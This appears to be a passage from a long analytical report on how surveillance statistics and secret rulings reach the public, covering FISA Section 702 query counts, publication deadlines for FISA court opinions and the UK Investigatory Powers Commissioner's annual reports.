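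The court had already treated rules on such searches as especially important. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that March, notes that a U.S. person query intrudes on the privacy of someone who "necessarily was not a target", and that agencies must record every search term they use. The public learned of the filter from this opinion, which the government released in September 2025. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) quotes the finding that selecting participants had "resulted in queries of raw information".

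The true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. Agents were using the filter by August 2024, and the FBI did not switch it off until early 2025, so the gap affects both reporting years. Earlier totals may be incomplete too, since it is unclear how long agents had been using it. ODNI's notes on the 7,413 figure explain duplicates and batches in detail but do not mention the filter. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) also points to a secret March 2026 ruling that, according to press reports, found similar tools in use at the FBI, the NSA and the CIA.

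Even the FISA court had relied on the count. In April 2024 it called the decline in FBI searches striking and thought it alone showed that the FBI was intruding less on Americans' privacy. Four months later the Justice Department discovered the filter. The court may still have been right, because the recorded decline was enormous. But agents who found the approval process burdensome could have turned to a tool that did not require it, and no record exists to show whether they did.

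### Had improper searches ended?

The Inspector General concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer appeared to be carrying out the widespread improper searches of a few years before. Those had included searches for people arrested at protests, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In the year after the 2024 law took effect, Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as U.S. person queries and found that 127 broke the rules, so 98.6% complied. (This total includes duplicates and covers a different twelve months, which is why it matches neither 5,518 nor 7,413.)

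Most of the mistakes were minor. Only 68 searches failed the main test, which requires a search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence and no broader than necessary. Of these, 37 contained typing errors, 13 were too broad, and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. Most of the other faulty searches lacked a lawyer's approval.

The inspector general cautioned that the review covered only one year, relied on the Justice Department's decisions about which searches were lawful, and did not recheck individual searches. The inspector general also described the filter but lacked the data to include it in the compliance rate.

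The Brennan Center read the same events differently. It argued in Just Security that the apparent decline was not a success, that the compliance rate was as uncertain as the total, and that officials might have missed abuses while the safeguards were not working. It was writing to persuade Congress to require agents to get a court's approval before reading Americans' messages.

The Brennan Center is right about the numbers, and the inspector general's report supports it. Nearly every use of the filter to read an American's messages would have broken at least the rules on approval and record-keeping. Nobody knows how many times agents used it that way, but if they had done so 1,000 times, for example, the compliance rate would have been about 89% instead of 98.6%.

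The inspector general's finding that mass improper searches had largely stopped is still plausible. The filter showed only people who had been in contact with a surveillance target, so an agent could hardly have used it to look up 19,000 campaign donors. The Justice Department's lawyers also thought that most filter searches would have passed the main test, because each one narrowed an earlier search. However, they could not examine the filter searches, and they assumed that the earlier search was lawful. The finding that 98.6% of searches complied is reliable only for the searches that the FBI recorded.

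The Brennan Center's main objection would remain even if every total were complete. If the Constitution requires a court's approval for these searches, then each search without it is a violation, even though the number has fallen from 3.4 million to several thousand.

### Making the figures harder to misread

Either the 212 applications or the 11 targets alone would have misled a reader. A second figure helps most when it can change independently of the first, such as a count of the people affected or a breakdown of searches by reason. The 2024 law requires ODNI to publish some figures of this kind. In 2025 the FBI used 3,934 search terms for Americans who were targets or subjects of its investigations and 786 primarily to protect the American concerned. The FBI began recording these reasons only in January, a month into the reporting year, so the figures by reason are not an exact breakdown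 of the total of 7,413. Similar figures for 2021 would have shown immediately that most of that year's increase concerned possible victims of hacking.

A government that publishes a total should also publish the rule used to count it, including any known errors. Without the batch rule, outsiders could not have guessed that the FBI counted some foreigners as Americans. Publishing the rule lets readers judge whether the total is likely to be too high or too low, though the error remains.

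When a method changes, publishers need to print the old and new series together for at least a few years. ODNI did this for the FBI's figures in its report for 2022. The same report shows how much a correction can change a trend. The NSA had found mistakes in its count of search terms for Americans. Correcting them lowered the combined total for the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center from 7,512 to 6,682 for 2017 and raised it from 9,707 to 13,892 for 2018, so the increase between the two years changed from 29% to 108%. Because ODNI printed both versions, readers could see that the NSA had corrected its records and could judge how far to trust the earlier figures.

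None of these measures would have revealed the filter, because the FBI's own records did not include it. To find such a gap, someone has to watch the system in use and ask which activities are never counted. Zeros deserve particular attention. For several years the FBI needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches made purely to find evidence of a crime. ODNI reported no such orders for 2021 or 2022, but it also reported that reviewers had found five cases in 2021 and one in 2022 in which agents should have obtained an order. A reader who saw only the zero might conclude that no search had required one. The FISA court also said it "strains credulity" that the FBI had made no searches for Americans purely to find evidence of a crime in a three-month period, as the government had reported.

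The FBI's deputy director must approve its most sensitive searches, such as those about politicians and journalists. The Inspector General also found that the FBI records the requests the deputy director approves but not those he turns down, so nobody can calculate how often he refuses. The Inspector General recommended recording both. The FBI answered that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the Inspector General replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

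## How do secret court rulings become public?

Since 2015 the law has required the government to publish the FISA court's significant rulings, with redactions where necessary. ODNI released the opinion that exposed the FBI's uncounted searches almost six months after the judge issued it. Between July and September 2025 ODNI published four significant rulings, each about six months old or less. In 2026 it missed the deadline for publishing a ruling on similar search tools, and that ruling was still secret when EPIC sued for it in late November.

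### What the law requires

The duty is in section 1872 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. It applies to any decision, order or opinion of the FISA court, or of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from it, that contains a "significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". A ruling on what counts as a search of an American's messages probably qualifies, but an ordinary wiretap order normally does not, because the judge is applying settled law to new facts. Congress specifically included interpretations of "specific selection term", the phrase that limits requests for business records. A loose reading of it could have brought back the bulk collection that Congress was ending in the same Act.

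Congress did not specify who decides whether an interpretation is significant. In practice the executive branch decides, because the Director of National Intelligence carries out the declassification review in consultation with the attorney general. The Justice Department must also give congressional committees a classified copy of each significant ruling within 45 days. Once officials have sent a ruling to Congress as significant, they can hardly argue that it is too minor to publish.

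After the review, the director must publish the ruling "to the greatest extent practicable". Congress did not define this phrase and allowed redacted versions, so the value of a release depends on how much officials black out. When it published the March 2025 opinion, ODNI (2025) said it had asked the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center which passages would damage national security if released. It had also asked whether the public interest justified releasing anything that would otherwise stay classified. ODNI added that the reviewers had made sure nobody was using redactions to hide violations of the law or avoid embarrassment. However, the court had examined the conduct of some of these agencies, and section 1872 gives nobody outside the executive branch a say in the redactions.

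The director can also issue a waiver to withhold a ruling completely, after determining that this is necessary to protect national security or properly classified intelligence sources or methods. The director must also publish an unclassified statement, written by the attorney general, that summarises how the court interpreted the law. The statement must describe, as far as national security allows, the context of the case and the statutes or constitutional provisions on which the court relied. It must also make clear that it is not part of the court's opinion. Even after a waiver, the public should learn that a significant ruling exists and roughly what legal question it settled.

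Before Congress created this duty, Senators Dianne Feinstein, Jeff Merkley, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall asked the FISA court to summarize its opinions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senators Ask Surveillance Court to Summarize Opinions*. Under the waiver, the Attorney General, whose department argued the government's side of the case, writes the summary instead.

### The 180-day deadline

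The 2015 law set no time limit. In April 2024 Congress required the director to finish each review as soon as practicable, and no later than 180 days after starting it. But the law sets no deadline for starting a review, so officials who wanted more time could begin late.

In September 2024, the court issued the first ruling after the 2024 law. ODNI (2025) published it on 2 May 2025, at least 214 days later. Either ODNI started its review more than a month after the ruling, or it missed the new deadline.

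Later releases were faster. The table uses dates from ODNI's announcements and from Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. When only the month of a ruling is available, the table gives the shortest and longest possible intervals.

| Ruling | Issued | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to Section 702 certifications | September 2024 | 2 May 2025 | 214–243 |
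| Refusal of a surveillance technique | January 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 161–191 |
| Refusal of the counternarcotics certification | 20 February 2025 | 19 August 2025 | 180 |
| Renewal of the older certifications | 18 March 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 178 |
| Approval of the revised counternarcotics certification | 9 April 2025 | 19 August 2025 | 132 |
| Renewal, with objections to search filters | 17 March 2026 | Still secret on 24 November 2026 | More than 252 |

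Two of these intervals are so close to 180 days that ODNI probably counted from the date of the ruling and used nearly all the time it had. The instruction to finish "as soon as practicable" seems to have had little effect. The April 2025 approval came out sooner only because ODNI published it together with the earlier refusal.

### What the counternarcotics refusal revealed

In its statistics for 2025, ODNI counted the February 2025 refusal as one of three Section 702 orders. The total would have been the same if the court had approved all three. ODNI published the total more than seven months after the opinion became public.

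The government had applied for a certification to use Section 702 against the international drug trade, a use Congress had made possible in 2024. The court objected to how the NSA and the CIA planned to handle information about Americans. Under FISA, information about a foreigner can count as foreign intelligence if it relates to a threat such as drug trafficking, but information about an American must be necessary for understanding or countering the threat. If a trafficker mentions an American relative in a message, for example, the message might relate to trafficking even though the relative's name is not necessary. The court approved the certification 48 days after the refusal, once the agencies had written the stricter test into their procedures.

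ODNI (2025) published both opinions and the agencies' procedures. Readers can work out from these documents which protection was missing from the government's first version and what the judges required instead. A count of orders or refusals would not provide that information.

The government's reading of the law in the drug case could also have changed how Americans' information was treated across the whole programme. While the application was pending, the court was considering whether to renew the older certifications on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and foreign governments. The judges appointed outside advisers to examine how the government's reading would affect the procedures for those certifications.

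The judges had settled the matter on 9 April, more than four months before the public could read about it, so publication came too late for anyone outside the court to contribute. Redactions also limit what readers learn. The January 2025 opinion, which ODNI (2025) released that July, shows that the court refused to allow a surveillance technique, but the technique itself is still classified.

A summary would have been a poor substitute for the March 2025 opinion. In the opinion, the court wrote that recent reforms seemed to be improving the FBI's compliance when it searched Section 702 material. It also described a filter that had let agents read Americans' messages without anyone counting the searches. ODNI's press release reported the first point but left out the second. An attorney general's summary under the waiver could be just as selective, and nobody outside government could tell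 without the opinion.

### The argument over secret law

Critics call the unpublished rulings secret law. Normally anyone can read how a court has interpreted a statute, and a legislature that dislikes the interpretation can change the statute. When the ruling is secret, most legislators and all voters may be wrong about what the government is allowed to do. The standard example is the bulk collection of telephone records. In Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law*, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center says the collection rested on the interpretation that every American's phone records were "relevant" to specific foreign intelligence investigations. She called this reading implausible, but hardly anyone was in a position to criticise it until the Snowden disclosures.

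The number of such rulings is uncertain, and neither figure given here is a complete count. The Intercept (2016) reported that the ACLU had identified 23 secret opinions from references in press reports and published rulings. The Brennan Center used documents it obtained through freedom of information requests to estimate that the government was still withholding 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013.

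The government justifies secrecy by arguing that the opinions contain facts about targets, techniques and technology that would help adversaries avoid surveillance. In 2025 ODNI redacted many of those facts and released the legal analysis. ODNI could do this because the public already knew that Section 702 existed and roughly how it worked.

Publishing a ruling is much harder when the legal question would itself reveal the programme. The government could not have published a ruling that everyone's phone records were relevant without disclosing that it was collecting them, however many names and technical details it blacked out. Secrecy also harms public debate most in these cases, because people don't know there is anything to debate. The waiver is Congress's compromise, but it may not help much here, because a summary clear enough to inform the public would reveal the programme, and a vague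 one could satisfy the law without telling readers what they needed to know.

### The ruling of 17 March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the FISA court approved another year of surveillance under Section 702 but objected to some of the tools agencies use to search the collected material. The opinion is secret, and the public knows about it through press reports and members of Congress who have read it or been briefed.

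*Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) summarises reports in *WIRED* and the *New York Times*. The *Times* based its account partly on the administration's unclassified talking points. According to these reports, agencies used filters to narrow intercepted data down to an American's messages. The court ruled that this counted as searching for the American and was subject to the same limits as other such searches, including approvals, written justifications and records. It ordered the agencies to rebuild the filtering tools.

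The Brennan Center concluded from press reports that the FBI, after switching off one filter in early 2025, had been using another, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. If so, this problem differs from the previous one, which the department's own lawyers discovered and reported to the court. The 2025 search totals for the FBI, the NSA and the CIA would also all be incomplete. Senator Alex Padilla wrote in a question to Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, that the department was appealing the parts of the ruling that restrict its filters.

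Meanwhile, the government kept publishing favourable figures, including a compliance rate of 98.9% for the FBI's searches for Americans. The agencies' fact sheets giving this rate, dated March 2026, did not mention the court's findings, though some of the fact sheets may have appeared before the ruling. A reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell that the court had objected to how the agencies were searching.

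#### A request instead of a law

The ruling came while Congress was deciding whether to renew Section 702. The Justice Department gave Congress a classified copy in April. In a letter of 13 April, Wyden (2026), a Democrat and the longest-serving member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told other legislators that the court had found "major compliance problems". He wanted the public to see the opinion before Congress voted.

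On 30 April he proposed a short extension of Section 702 that would also have forced the government to release the opinion immediately. He argued that the law already required publication and that his bill would change only the timing (Congressional Record, 2026). Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, objected. Congress then passed a 45-day extension without the provision. In return, The Intercept (2026) reported, Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to ask the government for the opinion.

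*Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, reproduces their letter. The two senators wrote that a declassification review was already under way and that they expected ODNI to publish the opinion within 15 days, by 15 May. The letter had no legal force, and the opinion did not appear. A few days before that date, The American Prospect (2026) had pointed out that Cotton's objection to the binding version left officials free not to publish it.

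Wyden then left a classified letter describing the findings in a secure office where senators and their cleared staff could read it, and urged them to do so before voting (Wyden, 2026). Senators could consider the letter when deciding how to vote, but they could not discuss its details in public or with their constituents. Dick Durbin, another senator who had read the ruling, could tell colleagues only that they would think differently about FISA and Americans' rights once they had seen it (VPNLab.io). In June, Republicans blocked another Wyden bill, which would have extended Section 702 for five weeks without changing any surveillance powers. Wyden's office (2026) accused them of letting the law expire to cover up abuses.

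#### The repeal of Section 702

Collection under Section 702 continued after the section's repeal on 12 June, because transition rules that Congress wrote years earlier keep the March authorisation in force until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service explains that communications companies must still obey the directives they received under that authorisation. The FISA court can hold a company in contempt if it ignores an order to comply, and companies that cooperate keep their protection against lawsuits. The court interpreted similar language the same way in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired.

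The approval of March 2026 therefore matters more than the usual yearly renewal. EPIC calls it the only legal document that allows the programme to continue. This description omits Congress's transition rules, but those rules only preserve what the court approved. Without the opinion, the public doesn't know what conditions the court attached to the current surveillance. The repeal did not remove the duty to publish the opinion, because section 1872 belongs to a different part of FISA that is still in force.

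#### The missed deadline

The administration twice indicated over the summer that the opinion would be released. In July, senators asked Blanche in writing whether he would declassify it by the 180-day deadline, and he answered "Yes." Jay Clayton, who was about to become Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the government was "working arduously to expeditiously declassify" it. The 180 days, counted from the date of the ruling, ended on 13 September. Almost two weeks later, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that ODNI had still not published it.

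On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff wrote to Clayton and Blanche, by then the director and the attorney general, accusing the administration of breaking the law. According to *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026), they argued that legislators needed to discuss the abuses openly while debating the future of Section 702. They demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by 6 November. Warner's office said that neither Tulsi Gabbard nor Bill Pulte, who led ODNI before Clayton, had responded to the committee leaders' request.

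Under section 1872, the 180 days run from the start of the review, so ODNI could argue in its defence that it started late and that the deadline was later than 13 September. That would be awkward, because the administration promises a review "within 180 days of issuance" in its own public documentation, and Blanche had accepted the deadline without suggesting another date. The argument would also have gained little time. If officials were already reviewing the opinion on 30 April, as Cotton and Warner wrote that day, the period ended on 27 October at the latest.

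The government has not publicly made this argument or any other. ODNI and the Justice Department did not immediately answer Starks's questions, and neither they nor the White House answered *WIRED*. Officials may prefer to wait and publish the opinion together with the result of the appeal, but section 1872 contains no exception for rulings under appeal. If they believe the opinion is too dangerous to release even with redactions, they can use the waiver. They would then have to publish the attorney general's summary, and there is no sign that they have published one.

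### Wyden's other warning

In a Senate speech in March 2026, Wyden also spoke of "another example of secret law related to Section 702" that directly affects Americans' privacy (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*). He said he had asked several administrations to declassify the matter and all had refused, although Gabbard had not yet replied. He predicted that Americans would be "stunned" by how long declassification had taken.

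Sources told Mother Jones that his warning concerned a different classified opinion, not the ruling of 17 March, as some journalists had assumed. He had asked earlier administrations to release the opinion, and the March ruling was only days old. The reported objections to search filters therefore do not reveal what the older opinion says.

Goitein takes the warning seriously because Wyden had warned, two years before the Snowden disclosures, about the secret interpretation that turned out to permit the bulk collection of telephone records. That record is a reason to want the matter declassified, but it is not evidence of what the interpretation he is warning about now permits. The long delay also shows a limit of section 1872. If the opinion dates from before 2015, the government may not accept that the duty covers it, and if it is more recent, officials may have decided that it was not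 significant enough to qualify.

### Can anyone enforce the duty?

Section 1872 sets no penalty for missing the deadline and does not give anyone an explicit right to sue, so people who want an opinion made public have relied on other laws.

The most obvious route is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency withholds them, but exempts properly classified information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued under FOIA for older FISA court opinions and argued that section 1872 required their release. A federal district court held that EFF could not rely on that section in a FOIA case. It did not decide whether the section's duty covers opinions from before 2015. The court also let the government withhold six significant opinions in full, after officials claimed that disclosing even a single word would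 endanger national security. EFF wrote that the decision had "blunted" a key part of the 2015 reform.

EPIC's suit is also a FOIA case. EPIC requested the March 2026 opinion in October and sued on 24 November because ODNI had not responded. EPIC has one advantage over EFF, because the opinion is recent and Blanche has already agreed that the deadline applies. The EFF decision came from another district court, so the judge in Washington does not have to follow it. But if the judge does follow it, the missed deadline will not by itself entitle EPIC to the opinion. The judge could order ODNI to process the request, and ODNI could then reply that the opinion is classified.

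These cases can also take years. The Cato Institute (2026) sued in October 2024 for FBI records about violations of the Section 702 rules, and 20 months later it was still arguing with the government over the records. EPIC filed its case less than four months before the March authorisation expires. Even if EPIC wins, the opinion could be released after the surveillance it authorised has ended or Congress has voted on a replacement.

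The ACLU tried a constitutional argument instead. After the Snowden disclosures, it and a Yale Law School clinic asked the FISA court for its opinions on the bulk collection of Americans' data. As the ACLU's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge* explains, they argued that the First Amendment requires the court to publish its legal opinions, with only the redactions needed to serve compelling government interests. That test would have been stricter than "practicable", and judges rather than intelligence officials would have applied it.

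One FISA court judge dismissed the request, but the full court revived it. According to the ACLU, this was the first decision that all the court's judges had issued together. The FISA courts later concluded that they had no power to hear such a claim, and the ACLU asked the Supreme Court to intervene. Americans for Prosperity's *Unlikely allies ask U.S. Supreme Court to hear case on "secret law"* describes a second question in the case, whether the FISA courts can release their own opinions without the executive branch's permission. The government argued that the Supreme Court could not review the lower courts' decisions, even if they were mistaken.

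The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021. It did not rule on the ACLU's argument, so whether the public has a constitutional right to read these opinions remains undecided. Justices Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor dissented. Vumetric's *No day in court* (2021) quotes their view that the case had "profound implications" for privacy and freedom of speech.

A plaintiff could still ask a judge to enforce section 1872 directly, without relying on FOIA or the First Amendment. The plaintiff would first have to show that private parties can enforce the section, and its wording provides little support for that.

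Congress has a stronger position, because intelligence officials hope it will restore Section 702 by the end of 2026. On the day of the Wyden and Schiff letter, the campaign group Demand Progress and 22 other organisations urged congressional leaders not to restore it while the administration withholds the opinion. So far Congress has not used this leverage effectively. In April it settled for a request and extended the law, and in June it let the law expire without obtaining the opinion.

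Supporters of reform expect the administration to try to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually completes in December. In late October, neither chamber's version included a renewal. If Congress renews the law this way before the opinion appears, the administration will have much less reason to publish the opinion. Otherwise the pressure will grow until 17 March 2027, when the government loses its authority to collect under Section 702.

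## What does the UK commissioner's annual report add?

Britain, unlike the United States, has no duty to publish significant surveillance rulings. When a Judicial Commissioner approves a warrant, the decision stays secret, and the public learns about this work mainly from the annual report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson. His inspectors visit the authorities that use covert powers, interview their staff and read their files, so he can often explain why something went wrong as well as how many times it happened. The report on 2024 came out in December 2025, and the report on 2025 came out on 29 October 2026.

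### What section 234 requires

Section 234 of the Investigatory Powers Act sets out what the commissioner's annual report must cover. The report must contain statistics on how authorities used their powers, including the number of warrants, and information about the results. It must also cover errors, the protection of lawyers' and journalists' confidential material, and the purposes for which agencies may examine data they collect in bulk. The report also has to cover the commissioner's office, including its funding and staff.

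The prime minister may remove passages from the report before publishing it, after consulting the commissioner. The grounds are wide. In his covering letter to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), Leveson lists them as harm to the public interest, national security, the prevention or detection of serious crime, the country's economic wellbeing, or the work of the authorities he oversees. As with the American waiver, the executive makes the decision. However, the prime minister must tell Parliament whether anything has been left out, so readers at least know when the published report is incomplete.

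In earlier years Leveson also sent the prime minister a separate letter with details too sensitive to publish. He sent none with the 2024 report, explaining that he had been able to cover every matter in the report itself "following fact and sensitivity checks". Those checks presumably let the authorities ask for vaguer wording before the report reaches the prime minister, who can remove material from it, so the absence of a secret letter is weaker evidence of openness than it seems.

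Leveson submitted the report on 24 July 2025, and Starmer laid it before Parliament 145 days later, on 16 December. Section 234 sets no deadline in days for publication, whereas the American law on court opinions sets a limit of 180 days. By the dates on IPCO's website, the reports on 2017 to 2023 appeared between 11 and 17 months after the end of the year they covered. The report on 2023 took the longest. Starmer (2025) presented it on 22 May 2025, and IPCO (2025) apologised to newsletter readers for the delay. IPCO has since replaced its chapters on individual authorities with chapters on themes, partly to save time. The report on 2025 took ten months, the shortest delay so far, but the new format makes it harder to follow one agency from year to year.

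Readers have few other ways to find out what inspectors discovered. A recent amendment gave IPCO the same absolute exemption from freedom of information requests that the intelligence agencies have. A British campaign group therefore cannot sue under freedom of information law for a document the government is withholding, as EPIC is trying to do in Washington.

### What the totals count

IPCO authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024. Almost all of them concerned communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. IPCO's monthly figures for these authorisations add up to 297,899, excluding any it handled outside its main computer system. Trained staff, not judges, decide most of these applications. Phone taps and computer hacking require a warrant and the double lock, but they are such a small share of the total that a sharp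 rise in either could go unnoticed.

The trends differ too. Applications for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and the end of 2024, while warrant applications stayed fairly level from 2022 to 2024. Applications to keep an undercover officer in place for more than a year rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten a month in 2024.

IPCO also carried out 393 inspections that year.

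| Type of body | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Police and other law enforcement | 157 |
| Local authorities | 84 |
| Prisons | 53 |
| Intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence | 36 |
| Departments whose ministers issue warrants | 4 |
| Other public authorities | 59 |

Each team's visit counts as one inspection, so a single agency can account for several. The number of inspections indicates how busy the inspectors were, but not how many of the roughly 600 authorities they examined or how closely.

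EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) gives three totals for communications data in 2025, taken from the latest annual report: 349,097 applications submitted, 316,961 applications authorised and 346,998 authorisations. There may be more authorisations than authorised applications because one application can lead to several authorisations, and because authorities approve their own most urgent requests. The gap of about 32,000 between applications submitted and authorised is not necessarily the number of refusals, since it could include applications that IPCO sent back for correction. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told a conference in November 2026 that authorities had approved more than 350,000 requests, which is higher than all three totals.

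Some of the most useful totals are very small. Police and other law enforcement agencies used four informants under 18 in 2024, compared with two in 2023 and four in 2022. Inspectors examined every case from 2024 and found none inappropriate or unnecessary, but they had to point out that officers should not consider cost-effectiveness when deciding whether to use a child. The public can see from the count that the practice is rare and can learn something from the inspectors' comment about how officers were thinking.

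### Why a number changed

Authorities grade each request for communications data by urgency, and IPCO aims to decide those marked Priority 2 within six hours. The share with this grade more than doubled after 2019, reaching 25% in April 2024. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade, in some cases breaching the official code of practice, and that routine requests were waiting longer as a result. A reader who saw only the 25% figure might have thought that the police were dealing with more emergencies. IPCO raised the misuse with police leaders and the authorities concerned, and by November the share was down to 18%.

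### An error by MI5 and GCHQ

Totals are even less informative about errors. During a 2023 inspection of MI5, the domestic security service, IPCO found that MI5 had arrangements with companies that handed over data voluntarily, some of which were telecommunications operators in at least part of their business. Under the code of practice then in force, agencies were not supposed to invite an operator to disclose communications data by relying on an exemption from data protection law. GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, interpreted the rule the same way as MI5.

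Data protection law normally requires companies to be open with customers about how they use personal information. In May 2024, MI5 argued that the companies needed no exemption from this duty, because Parliament had passed public laws that let them give information to the agencies. GCHQ made the same argument. Leveson called it "wholly unrealistic" to expect customers to know such complex legislation. He added that customers would not necessarily expect a company to hand over their confidential data just because the law allowed it.

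The commissioner concluded that both agencies had committed a "relevant error", a breach of one of the rules he oversees. The error was not a crime, because a company's consent makes the disclosure lawful. He accepted that they could hardly follow the rule strictly, since the legal definition of an operator is very broad and the agencies often cannot tell in advance whether the information they want counts as communications data. The government dropped the rule from the new code, which came into force in June 2025.

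In a table, this case would add one or two to the number of errors. Leveson explains the agencies' legal reasoning and why he rejected it, and reveals that the government resolved the dispute by removing the rule. He does not name the companies or estimate how many customers' data the agencies received.

### Errors that harm people

The commissioner must tell a person about an error that affected them only if the error is serious, meaning that it caused them significant prejudice or harm, and if telling them is in the public interest. The intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency reported more errors in 2024 than in 2023. None of the errors that authorities reported in 2024 was serious, according to the annual report's summary. The report on 2025 records four serious errors, according to EconoTimes.

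These numbers may leave out some of the harm that surveillance causes, because a count of rule-breaking could miss cases where nobody broke a rule. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes a case from the report on 2025 in which GCHQ wrongly linked members of the public to terrorism. GCHQ was searching communications data for unknown suspects, and some of the people it identified used an internet application that worked in an unusual way. It did not know that this made its method unreliable. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them, copied the contents of their devices and took biometric data such as fingerprints. IPCO found that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and wrote that intelligence "can sometimes simply be wrong".

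### Criticism that returns each year

Because inspectors return to the same authorities, the reports also show how long a problem has lasted. Police forces manage intercepted material on an ageing computer system run by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office planned to launch a replacement in 2020, then restarted the project in 2021 with a target of 2025/26. In July 2024 it told IPCO that it would no longer build one and that police forces would have to develop their own. Leveson called it "unacceptable" that there was no plan to give every force a lawful system before the old one closes. He had urged the Home Office for years to prioritise the replacement, with little effect.

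Another repeated criticism concerns missing storage devices. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their USB sticks, laptops and tablets. Its report on 2024 disclosed that both agencies could not find a "considerable number", some of which might have held top secret material, although most were encrypted or locked with a PIN. IPCO blamed poor records of who had been issued with what. The public learned the rough scale of the losses only in the next year's report, which, as Martin reported, gave GCHQ's estimate that its own losses were "in the thousands" and criticised how long GCHQ had taken to investigate. GCHQ attributed the problem to faulty records and told Martin that it had acted on all of IPCO's recommendations. IPCO did not allege that any device had reached an adversary, and GCHQ declined to tell Martin whether it knew of any unauthorised access.

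Leveson has been more successful when he could demand information directly. Under an agreement with the United States, British agencies can obtain messages from American companies. An ordinary interception warrant covers future messages for up to six months, but an American company may also hand over years of old ones. Leveson thought MI5 was giving too little consideration to whether such requests were proportionate. MI5 replied that a Judicial Commissioner had to consider only whether targeting the person was justified, not each account. Leveson disagreed, but avoided a long legal argument by using his statutory powers to require every authority to state the period from which it wanted old data. MI5 began to comply in late 2024.

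### The Foreign Office's refusal

IPCO's inspectors can report only on what they can see. When they inspected the Foreign Office in November 2023, they noticed that some applications referred to documents the inspectors had not read. The applications asked the Foreign Secretary to authorise activity overseas that would otherwise be unlawful. IPCO asked for the documents, but officials refused.

On 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Cameron, confirmed the refusal, saying that the documents were outside IPCO's remit. The Foreign Office offered a summary of his conclusions instead, as it had done before. No public authority had previously refused the commissioner a document. Leveson reviewed the refusal himself and decided that Cameron was wrong. He asked the new Foreign Secretary to reconsider and backed this with a formal request under his power to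 compel disclosure. IPCO received the documents in September.

Leveson wrote that it is for IPCO, not the authority under inspection, to decide which documents are relevant. The outcome supports him, but reaching it took ten months from the inspection and a change of government. The dispute came to light only because the applications happened to mention the documents.

### When the overseer is misled

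False information is more dangerous than a refusal, because a refusal at least tells the commissioner that something is missing. Leveson discovered this in the case of a neo-Nazi informant known as Agent X. Starmer (2025), in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5*, told Parliament that the High Court had found in July that MI5 had misled the court, the commissioner and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. Leveson mentioned the case in the introduction to his report on 2024 but left the details for later, because IPCO did no inspections on it that year. His letter to the prime minister, written three weeks after the judgment, praised a "generally strong culture of compliance" among the authorities he oversees. That may be true of the hundreds of bodies he inspects, but one of the most powerful had given him false information.

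He later investigated the matter separately. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), he sent a secret version of his report to ministers and the courts on 6 July 2026 and gave the government an open version two days later. The government placed the open version in the parliamentary libraries. By 16 July, ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) had reported the findings and the government's plans to tighten oversight of MI5. Publication can evidently take days instead of months when the courts and ministers are waiting for a report.

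IPCO also depends on funding from the Home Office, which it inspects. The Home Secretary gave it £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before, and IPCO has reduced the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13. Leveson warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. If that happened, a fall in the number of problems IPCO finds would not necessarily mean that authorities were behaving better.

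### Secret directions under the 1984 Act

An overseer's report can also leave out an entire programme that the government has not acknowledged. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let ministers give telephone companies secret directions in the interests of national security. Ministers used these directions to make companies supply communications data in bulk to GCHQ and MI5. The government first acknowledged this in November 2015.

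Surveillance commissioners had existed since the 1980s, but the 1984 Act did not give them responsibility for the directions. Some of them informally checked how the agencies used the data. Their public reports gave the numbers of interception warrants and individual data requests but did not reveal the bulk collection. Early in 2015 the prime minister asked the Interception of Communications Commissioner, whose office was one of IPCO's predecessors, to oversee the directions. The commissioner published the first full review of them in July 2016. That October the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that the collection had breached the right to privacy until the government acknowledged it.

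Readers did not know how the government was using the power, so they could not ask what was missing from the totals. The same was true of the American letters on the 212 business records applications.

### Notices to companies

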